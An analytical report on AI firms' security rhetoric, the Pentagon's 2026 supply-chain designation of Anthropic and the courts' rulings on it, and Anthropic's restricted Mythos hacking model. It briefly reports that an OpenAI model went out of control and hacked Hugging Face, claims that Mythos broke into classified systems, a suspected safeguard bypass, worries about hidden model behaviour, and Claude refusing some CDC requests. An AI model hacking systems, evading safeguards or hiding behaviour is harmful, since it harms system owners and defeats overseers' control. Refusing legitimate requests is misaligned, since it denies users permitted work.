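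Anthropic (2025) asked officials to treat powerful AI as "a critical national asset". It expected systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It discussed chips in terms of threat and wanted to keep China behind, but when it discussed testing, it described a hazard that any model could pose, including its own. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at supporting some steps in developing biological weapons. It also reported that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about such weapons, even when the wording was clearly malicious.

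In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), Google wrote of a "global AI competition" but hardly mentioned China outside a passage on patents. It complained more about restrictive rules, at home and abroad, than about any enemy.

Meta mostly defended open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. It warned that export controls on them would let Chinese companies "set the AI standard on which the world builds", according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, a column whose author's partner works at Anthropic. Amazon focused on electricity, training and government purchasing, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*.

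| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat named | Chinese Communist Party; burdensome laws | China and other adversaries; theft of models; biological weapons | Loss of the American lead; restrictive rules | Chinese companies setting the world's standard | Too little electricity to stay competitive |
| To be protected | American lead; "democratic AI" | American lead and security | American lead; access to markets | American dominance through open models | American competitiveness |
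| Export controls | Strict for China, looser for most others | Tighter, including the H20 chip and some model weights | Lighter for American cloud companies | None on open models | No main request |
| Energy and permits | Faster permits; priority orders for turbines and transformers | 50 more gigawatts by 2027; faster permits | Reform of permits and the grid | No main request | Faster approval of nuclear plants and power lines |
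| Federal override of state law | Yes, for companies in a voluntary programme | No request | Yes, for frontier models | Complaint about differing state rules | No main request |
| Government testing | Voluntary | Build capacity now; compulsory if evidence of critical risk appears | Voluntary | No main request | No main request |
| Lab security | Classified threat intelligence; faster clearances | New security standards; links to intelligence agencies | Sharing of threat information | No main request | No main request |
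| Copyright | Protect training as fair use | No request | Protect fair use and data mining | Executive order declaring training fair use | No main request |

### Whom the requests would bind

Most of the requests would free the company making them from a rule or a cost. Fair use, for example, is the American doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. If it applied to AI training, developers would not have to pay for licences. Google also wanted developers not to be held responsible when customers misuse a model.

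OpenAI proposed that companies receive protection from state laws on the security of frontier models in exchange for voluntarily working with federal testers. Its example was California's SB 1047, a bill the governor had vetoed six months earlier.

The new restrictions the companies asked for would often have fallen mainly on others. A ban on selling the H20 to China would cost Nvidia money. OpenAI suggested putting turbines and transformers under the Defense Production Act, which would make other customers wait longer. Anthropic wanted to restrict exports of certain model weights, which would have burdened Meta more than Anthropic, since Anthropic keeps its own weights private. The main exception is Anthropic's statement that developers "like Anthropic" should have to test their systems if there is evidence of critical security risks. That rule would bind Anthropic itself, but only after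 the government had built the means to judge the evidence.

The companies used security language in an unusual way, mostly to seek relief from government rules. In the Copenhagen School's model, an emergency frees a government from the rules that normally bind it. Few of the companies' requests came close to an extraordinary measure. The closest was probably OpenAI's idea of a "national security waiver" from environmental review for new AI infrastructure.

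### What the Action Plan granted

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. In the foreword, Trump called technological dominance "a national security imperative". The law firm Davis Polk counted more than 100 policy actions in the plan.

The companies did best on energy and open models. The White House promised faster permits for data centres and power plants under the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!" It said open models had "geostrategic value" and left developers to decide whether to release them, which was most of what Meta had wanted.

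The AI companies got less of what they wanted on state law. The White House told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money for AI, but said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. Fully overriding state laws would require an act of Congress, as OpenAI had conceded in a footnote. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

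The plan made the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, responsible for evaluating frontier models for security risks. Anthropic had asked the government to preserve the institute, and OpenAI had suggested "reimagining" it. The work has continued, and CAISI's parent agency, NIST, later looked for companies to run open-weight models for the evaluations, according to MeriTalk's *NIST seeks industry to host AI models for national security reviews*. The White House did not make testing compulsory, but it told intelligence agencies to give priority to intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, which Anthropic had also requested.

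Anthropic's most specific request was for controls on the H20, which officials kept in place for only three months. The plan had no section on copyright, although Trump said at its launch that nobody could run a successful AI programme while paying for every article and book.

It is hard to tell whether any submission changed the plan. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations reflected its own, but this doesn't prove that it influenced them. Trump had promised more energy and less regulation before the consultation opened. His officials also added things that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not asked for, such as deleting references to diversity and climate change from federal guidance on AI risk. The best evidence of influence would be officials adopting an unusual request from one company that they had previously opposed, and the short-lived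 H20 ban comes closest to this.

### Did the race make every choice a matter of survival?

In the law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the submissions as evidence of the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each month gained in AI development does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so a country should win the race first and write the rules afterwards. Abiri argues that talk of a race turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into "binary questions of national survival" and makes the case against regulation "nearly irresistible".

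In its submission to the AI Action Plan consultation, OpenAI argued about copyright that if Chinese developers could use any data and American ones lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". This argument omits licences, levies and opt-outs, which are options between free use and no use. More than 400 Hollywood figures, including Ben Stiller and Cynthia Erivo, told the same consultation that AI companies could negotiate licences, as other industries do.

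The view that AI companies use the rivalry with China to oppose regulation fits Anthropic poorly. Abiri quotes the company as urging the government to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment", but the sentence in Anthropic's submission continues "at the federal agencies". It concerns how civil servants obtain AI tools, not oversight of AI developers. Anthropic used the rivalry mainly to ask for more government testing and tighter controls, so framing AI as a race can support regulation as well as oppose it.

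Appeals to competition with China did not always succeed. Almost every senator voted against the ban on state AI laws, although its supporters had warned that China would win the AI race without it. The White House fully accepted the framing of AI development as a race but still left copyright out of its AI Action Plan.

Abiri also examines whether the Regulation Sacrifice would achieve its own aim. It would do so only if a lead gained by deregulating lasts, rules slow developers substantially, and being first improves security more than haste harms it.

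The evidence on the first point is fairly strong. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and nearly twelve times as much private investment. Abiri adds that the gap on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. This figure is weaker evidence because the best models were already close to full marks, so the gap had to shrink. The trend has lasted, however. In 2026, WDEZ, a radio station's news site, reported that open-weight models from Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek rivalled the top American systems.

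A short lead could still matter if AI starts to speed up AI research, as Aschenbrenner and some think tanks expect. Fast diffusion is also a problem for Abiri's argument, because if Chinese developers release equally capable models a few months later, American rules alone cannot keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

In its submission, OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures but did not estimate how much any of them would delay a model. It did give figures for delays caused by permits and purchasing rules. Power lines can take ten years or more to complete, and security approval for selling cloud software to federal agencies takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector. A government could shorten these delays without changing AI safety laws.

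The third condition is the hardest to test because nobody can compare the outcomes of hasty and careful AI development in the United States. Abiri argues that haste would make disinformation, biological weapons and loss of control more likely. Anthropic's own results on biological weapons give this some support, but they come from tests, and no one has used them to show that slower development would have been safer.

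### The case for listening to the companies

The companies have information about their models that officials cannot easily get. In March 2025, few people outside the AI labs could have measured whether a new model helped with biological weapons, and Anthropic volunteered a result that reflected badly on its own product.

Some of the dangers have since appeared outside the laboratory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned the Senate in July 2023 of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years. By spring 2026, frontier models had become very good at hacking. Later that year, an OpenAI model went out of control and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. WDEZ reported that Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because American companies restrict the use of their closed models for cybersecurity.

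The attack supports the companies' warnings that AI is dangerous, but not OpenAI's account of where the danger comes from, because the attacker was an American company's product and the defender needed a Chinese one. It also gives some support to Meta's argument for open models, although the model that helped the defender was Chinese rather than American.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers have used a supposed arms race to decide for themselves how much risk the public should bear. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later developed methods for judging the safety of nuclear power. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should measure risks, and the public and its representatives should decide which are acceptable. He proposed a ceiling for nuclear power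 of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. Engineers worked to such limits during the Cold War, so a race with China is not in itself a reason to do without them.

The timing of the companies' appeals also calls for some caution. Platformer observed that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek's success to promote policies they already wanted. Meta's *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* had already made the same national security case for open models in November 2024, two months before R1. The argument can still be right, and DeepSeek was good evidence for it.

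### The price of being a national asset

A company that appeals to national security can win government contracts, faster permits and limits on its foreign competitors. The appeal also strengthens the case for state control, because officials may conclude, as Aschenbrenner did, that a private company should not command something as important as a weapon.

In June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Dunya News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*. Anthropic shut off the models for everyone in response. It said officials believed someone had found a way around a safeguard against using Fable 5 to look for software vulnerabilities. The San Juan Daily Star reported that the company had less than 90 minutes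 to comply, and that the concern came from a paper by researchers at Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it.

The order took the form of an export control. Anthropic had recommended export controls for certain model weights in 2025, but this one restricted who could use a model that never left the company's computers. Congress had given officials wide discretion over exports, so the order may not have broken any rule. It is still much closer to an extraordinary measure than the published chip thresholds are. Days later, people close to the talks did not know who could approve the models' return or whether other companies would face the same standard.

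Officials would have worried about a hacking tool whatever its maker had called it, so Anthropic's language in 2025 did not cause the order. But a company that has called its technology a critical national asset has a weak case for objecting when the government treats it as one. Trump soon told Axios that he no longer considered Anthropic a security concern, and the company has since released newer models. Anthropic was in a separate dispute with the Pentagon over the limits it sets on military use.

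By then the companies' positions had diverged. OpenAI (2025) had welcomed the Action Plan in an October letter and asked mainly for more energy. Amazon had also praised the plan and called for power and data centres, before findings by its researchers triggered the action against Anthropic. Anthropic still wanted strict export controls, along with standards for how openly developers report on their work.

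Meta's position changed the most. After disappointing results with its open models, it turned to a closed family, Muse, then returned to open models in August 2026 with the Glimmer series. In an essay that month, Mark Zuckerberg urged the United States to compete with China but also to prevent "government tyranny" over AI, according to Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China*. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported that he asked for fewer restrictions on training data, as Meta had in 2025. He also opposed blocking foreign open models, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima, although these models were the competition he had warned about.

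An open letter hosted by Microsoft (2026) the same month argued that American leadership would depend on a strong open ecosystem rather than on "one frontier AI model". A technology spread across every business is much harder for a government to seize or switch off than a single strategic asset, so this version of the security argument is less risky for the companies making it.

Appealing to national security may not spare AI companies from government oversight. In August 2026 officials were considering whether to extend a new framework for frontier AI to open models, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). They did not plan to publish the framework, partly for national security reasons, and some people in the industry complained of little guidance on how it would work. That autumn, chief executives of AI companies signed an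 accord with the White House. By late 2026 the companies were negotiating over rules that the public could not see, whereas they had made their 2025 requests in a public consultation.

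## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in 2026

In 2025 Anthropic asked the government to treat powerful AI as a critical national asset. On 27 February 2026 Donald Trump and his secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to national security. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Two federal courts have issued opposite rulings on the measures that followed.

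### Two limits in a contract

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a detailed history of the dispute. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

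In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but wanted assurances on the last two. These limits were already in force and the Pentagon wanted to change the terms, though news reports often describe the assurances as a new demand by Anthropic.

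Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft contracts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January Hegseth required the Pentagon's AI contracts to allow "any lawful use".

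Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

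Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that it was indispensable. They can be reconciled, because an army that depends on a product has more reason to worry about an unreliable supplier. It is harder to explain why Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, to say they were "very close" to a deal.

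### A threat announced on social media

On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump posted that Anthropic was putting American lives and national security at risk. He ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that Anthropic wanted to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He told his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and barred every company that worked with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

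Trump's and Hegseth's posts have most of the features of a securitizing move. The two men held the highest authority over the armed forces, wanted to protect soldiers' lives and the president's command of the military, named an enemy, and demanded immediate action. But they did not claim that the country's survival was at stake, so a strict reader of the Copenhagen School might call the posts an accusation of disloyalty more than a claim of existential threat. The choice of enemy was also unusual. The congressional commissions had warned about China and the scientists about the technology, whereas Trump and Hegseth warned about an American company's influence over its own model.

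The posts are also a good test of Wæver's early idea that the utterance is itself the act. Agencies began cutting off Claude the same day, and the reason given in an internal State Department message was "Per POTUS". Michael's risk memo is dated 2 March, one business day after the announcement it was meant to justify. Lin had to decide whether a cabinet secretary's post could be a legally final government decision. She ruled that the ban on commercial dealings was final because it took effect immediately and contractors had good reason to obey it. She did not decide whether the instruction to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk was also final.

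But the posts worked quickly because their audience was civil servants, who answer to the president, and defence contractors, who depend on Pentagon money. Neither group was free to reject the claim in the way securitization theory assumes.

### What the designation does

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two laws. Congress passed the older one, now section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, in 2010, when it feared that a global computer industry had left military systems open to attack. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, such as those used for intelligence work or weapons. The law defines supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions named "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

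The 2010 law omits the usual procedure for barring a contractor because foreign spies, its intended targets, would rarely ask for a hearing. Instead, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tell Congress which alternatives he considered.

The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines supply-chain risk more broadly. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that an excluded company has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, calls the act "rarely used". Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the judges the government typically reserves the label for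 companies from countries it regards as adversaries.

After the designation, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

Trump and Hegseth had announced measures that went much further than either law provides for. Anthropic filed two lawsuits challenging the measures on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington, with very different results.

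| Measure | Legal basis | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products | None named in Trump's post | Lin ruled that the order was retaliation and that agencies could not carry it out |
| Military contractors stop all business with Anthropic | None, as government lawyers conceded | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Exclusion from sensitive military systems | Law of 2010 | Lin set it aside |
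| Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain | Law of 2018 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| Compulsion to supply Claude without limits | Defense Production Act | Hegseth threatened it but chose the designation |

The ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic is the clearest extraordinary measure in the dispute. It would have covered dealings that had nothing to do with the military, and Hegseth had no legal power to order it. His lawyers argued that because he lacked the authority, he could not have meant what he wrote. The exclusion under the 2018 law is exceptional mainly in its target, since Congress had already given officials the power, though few people expected them to use it on an American company over contract terms.

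### The government's case

The government's main argument is about who commands the armed forces. Congress and the courts already limit what soldiers may do. If a supplier adds its own limits, an unelected company can forbid something that the law allows and the president has ordered. Michael called this an "operational veto". He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception, but a commander under attack may not have time to do so.

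A military operation in January made the worry more concrete. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that press reports in the court record identify the contractor as the software company Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the question raised concern that Anthropic might make its software stop working.

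The government also argued on technical grounds that a company that disapproved of a war could in principle change how the next version of its model behaves without telling anyone. Anthropic trains every new version of Claude, and nobody can fully inspect a large AI model for hidden behaviour. In 2025, Claude had already refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version.

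The Pentagon argued that cancelling its own contracts would not have been enough. Defence companies had built Claude into products they sold to the military, so Anthropic would have remained in the supply chain as a subcontractor.

### The company's case

Anthropic replied that it had never claimed a role in military decisions. Amodei wrote in February that the Pentagon makes those decisions and that his company had never objected to a particular operation. Before the designation, he had also told officials that Anthropic did not object to how the military had used Claude in the incident Michael described. Anthropic regarded the two limits as statements about its product, and a manufacturer may know better than its customer what its product cannot yet do safely.

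Anthropic also denied that it could interfere. It cannot see what the military types into Claude, and it cannot alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Each new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it before approving it. The two limits therefore existed only as written terms. The trouble at the disease agency came from safeguards on the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix it.

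Anthropic said that a dissatisfied customer could simply buy elsewhere. The designation instead marked the company as untrustworthy to every other customer. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about it, and the company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. It argued that the government was punishing it for disagreeing in public, and it could cite officials' continued interest in its products as evidence. In April, for instance, the White House was discussing joint work on Anthropic's new Mythos model.

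The government abandoned some of its technical claims during the litigation. On 17 March Michael warned in a sworn statement that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. In his second statement, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully see.

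The worry about new versions is partly justified, because testing cannot find every flaw. But it applies equally to any company that might replace Anthropic, so the government's case depends on whether Anthropic deserved less trust than other suppliers. The Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concern about the company before March 2026. Officials could fairly answer that they have to judge a supplier before it betrays them, and that a company ready to defy the secretary of war in public might go further in private. That is a reason for caution, though one would also expect a supplier with nothing to hide to refuse openly.

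### Two courts, two verdicts

Courts are an unusual audience in securitization theory because they decide whether powers a legislature has already granted cover a new case, rather than granting the government new ones. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) reports that she rejected what she called the "Orwellian notion" of branding an American company a potential adversary. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

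Lin held in her order that the 2010 law concerns secret sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She found that Hegseth had never seriously considered milder measures. Pentagon rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it while negotiating the contract. His memo partly blamed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which Lin took as evidence that officials were punishing speech. She wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

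The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial loss to one company against court interference in the supply of military AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September they upheld the designation under the 2018 law, 2–1.

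Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on the ordinary meanings of words in that law, which covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, quotes the majority's definitions in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026): to manipulate is to skilfully arrange, operate or control, and to deny is to decline to grant or allow. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so it could cover a supplier with no bad motive.

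The majority responded to the point about remote access by noting that Anthropic shapes Claude each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. It accepted Hegseth's "clean break" as an alternative to examining every contractor's use of Claude. It held that the lack of advance notice did no harm, since Anthropic later received the evidence, replied to it and lost. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions about AI.

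Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as an act of deception because the law's other verbs include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk becoming a national security threat too.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The appeals court majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 law. The judges disagree mainly over motive, since Lin found retaliation and the appeals judges did not.

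The appeals ruling reveals more than Lin's about how an audience responds to a security claim. Lin rejected both the threat and the measures. Katsas and Rao agreed that Claude's place in the supply chain posed a risk, but they did not adopt Hegseth's story of betrayal or treat the company as an enemy. They did not need to, because the definition of the risk ignores motive. Officials can obtain formal support under it by pointing to a contract term and a technical ability. In the terms of the Paris School, a 2018 purchasing rule secured much of the support that officials would otherwise have had to win through persuasive speech.

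### Did the government need the public?

Morning Consult, a polling company, surveyed 1,976 American adults online on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum and two days before the posts. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, commissioned the survey and published the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026).

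When asked about penalizing Anthropic, 47% of respondents called it government overreach and 29% called it necessary for national security. Forty-five percent opposed using emergency laws to force an AI company to comply, 35% supported it and 20% were unsure. Most Republicans (54%) supported using these laws, while most Democrats (57%) opposed it. Thirty percent of all respondents had no settled view of supply-chain designations.

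These figures are weak evidence that the public rejected the government's claim. 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute and only 12% had heard a lot, so many were reacting to the pollster's short description of it. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), the memo that reported the results, begins with the Pentagon levelling "threats and ultimatums", which is hardly neutral wording. The poll was also taken before Trump and Hegseth had made their case in full. It does show that they acted without majority support, and that no majority had formed against them.

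Specialists were more one-sided. The court docket lists fifteen briefs filed for Anthropic in late April, from groups including former military service secretaries, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. It lists one for the government, from a fellow of the America First Policy Institute. In an earlier brief, 149 former judges argued that national security is no exception to the ordinary rules of judicial review, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that wrote the brief. The imbalance is large, although people who file briefs are not a fair sample of expert opinion.

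None of this stopped the exclusion under the 2018 law. Hegseth needed no new vote, unlike Tony Blair before the invasion of Iraq, because Congress had given its formal support eight years earlier with other threats in mind. He did have to notify Congress, and he sent its committees six identical letters that did not discuss alternatives to the designation. Lin noted that Congress had not asked for more information.

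A government can therefore take an unusual security measure without persuading most people, if an existing law is broad enough to cover it. Public opinion about Anthropic was the same for all three measures, but their outcomes differed in a way that fits this explanation. No law authorized the contractor ban, and government lawyers gave up defending it. The designation under the narrow law of 2010 failed in court, while the one under the broader law of 2018 has survived so far.

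### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's. Frazier (2026) supports the first point in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*. He objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress had itself described the threats it was worried about.

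As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. If the full court adopts Henderson's reading, the Pentagon will still be free to stop buying Claude, but it will need another legal ground to make its contractors stop too. The exclusion stays in force in the meantime.

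## Claude Mythos and the fear of AI hacking in spring 2026

In April 2026, while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its offices, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a new model it considered too good at hacking to release publicly. By 1 May the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, was reportedly testing the model on Microsoft software (Curry, 2026, *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*). Six weeks later a senator repeated an NSA account that Mythos had broken into nearly all of the government's classified systems. Most of the government's measures that spring were voluntary, but one order took two of Anthropic's models offline for more than two weeks.

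### How hacking became a security matter

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde decided in their 1998 book that hacking did not need a category of its own, because they thought an attack on computers would not spread to other areas of security. Hansen and Nissenbaum disagreed in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009). By then the White House had published a national strategy for cyberspace, and NATO was backing a cyber defence centre in Estonia. Hansen and Nissenbaum described cyber security as computer security plus securitization. An engineer who wants a program to have fewer bugs is doing computer security, but warning that the bugs could bring down the country is a securitizing move.

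Hansen and Nissenbaum found three habits of argument that are especially strong in cybersecurity. One, which they called hypersecuritization, imagines many disasters happening almost at once and setting each other off. In a 1996 RAND exercise, hackers looted Western banks, viruses crashed planes and trains, airbases lost power and cash machines failed. Nothing on that scale had ever happened. People who warned of nuclear war could point to Hiroshima, so those who warned of cyber disaster, lacking such a precedent, drew analogies to other events, as in "electronic Pearl Harbor". They can be accused of exaggerating, but the size of the disaster they imagine also makes it risky to ignore them.

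Speakers also appeal to ordinary experience. In June 2007 a server failure at the Danish Medicines Agency left 20,000 people without their prescriptions for two days. Someone who has been through that, or has had a credit card misused online, will find the larger scenario easier to believe. Speakers hold users partly responsible as well, since a careless person's infected computer can be used to attack others. FBI officials once suggested licensing computer owners like drivers.

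The third habit, technification, is to treat an issue as one that only technical experts can settle. Few outsiders can check what the experts say, and military and commercial secrecy hides much of the evidence. In spring 2007, for example, attacks shut down the websites of Estonia's president, parliament and two largest banks. Estonian officials said they had traced some of the attacks to addresses in Vladimir Putin's administration. Russia replied that hackers could have borrowed the addresses, and the public had no way to judge. NATO sent specialists but did not accept the claim about Russia or treat the attacks as military action. Hansen and Nissenbaum warned against confusing technification with desecuritization. Both can make an issue less alarming, but technification also removes it from public debate.

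### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced on 7 April that it would share Mythos Preview only with selected organisations, so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase were among the eleven launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use.

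The announcement has much of the form of a securitizing move. Anthropic wanted to protect the software behind banks, medical records and power grids. It named state-sponsored hackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, expected such abilities to spread soon, and said the consequences for national security "could be severe". But it did not say that any country's survival was at stake and, unlike RAND, it did not describe one failure setting off the next. It asked other companies to join and governments to help, which requires no emergency powers.

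Anthropic restricted only itself. Holding back a product costs money, so the decision is some evidence that the company believed its warning. The decision was also good advertising, because participants could buy access once the free use ran out.

Anthropic soon connected the danger to everyday life. A May update to its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw, since repaired, that would have let a criminal run a fake bank website that looked genuine to customers. It also reports that the model helped one bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. The company advised software developers to be more persistent with users who do not install updates. The ordinary user is both a possible victim and a weak point, as in Hansen and Nissenbaum's account.

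Outsiders could check only part of this. For many of the flaws, Anthropic published just a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from a document. The hash does not reveal the document's contents, but once the company releases the document, anyone can use the hash to confirm that it is the original. Anthropic had good reason to withhold the details, since details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers.

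The best check in the May update covers open-source software. Mythos Preview had estimated that 6,202 of the flaws it found there were serious. Security firms working with Anthropic, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of them. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would still be serious. The update gives no similar breakdown for the more than ten thousand serious flaws that the partners had found in their own software.

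In early June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, including power, water and health care companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

### "Almost all of our classified systems"

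Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the most alarming claim about Mythos on 11 June, at an open hearing of the Senate Banking Committee. The committee's notice of the hearing, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses from a trade association and three research organisations, and none from the NSA or Anthropic.

Warner told the hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks. His source was General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Warner used this extreme claim to argue for an ordinary kind of regulation, in which the government would require tests of the most advanced models before their release. Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America*, an unsigned blog post, quotes him as adding "thank God it was Anthropic",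 because a less ethical company might not have volunteered for testing.

Warner had said something similar on 16 April, nine days after Anthropic's announcement. Semafor's *Sen. Warner says job disruptions from AI are a 'hair on fire' moment* quotes him on the tool's "ability" to break into almost any of the most secure systems. By June he was describing such break-ins as something the model had already done.

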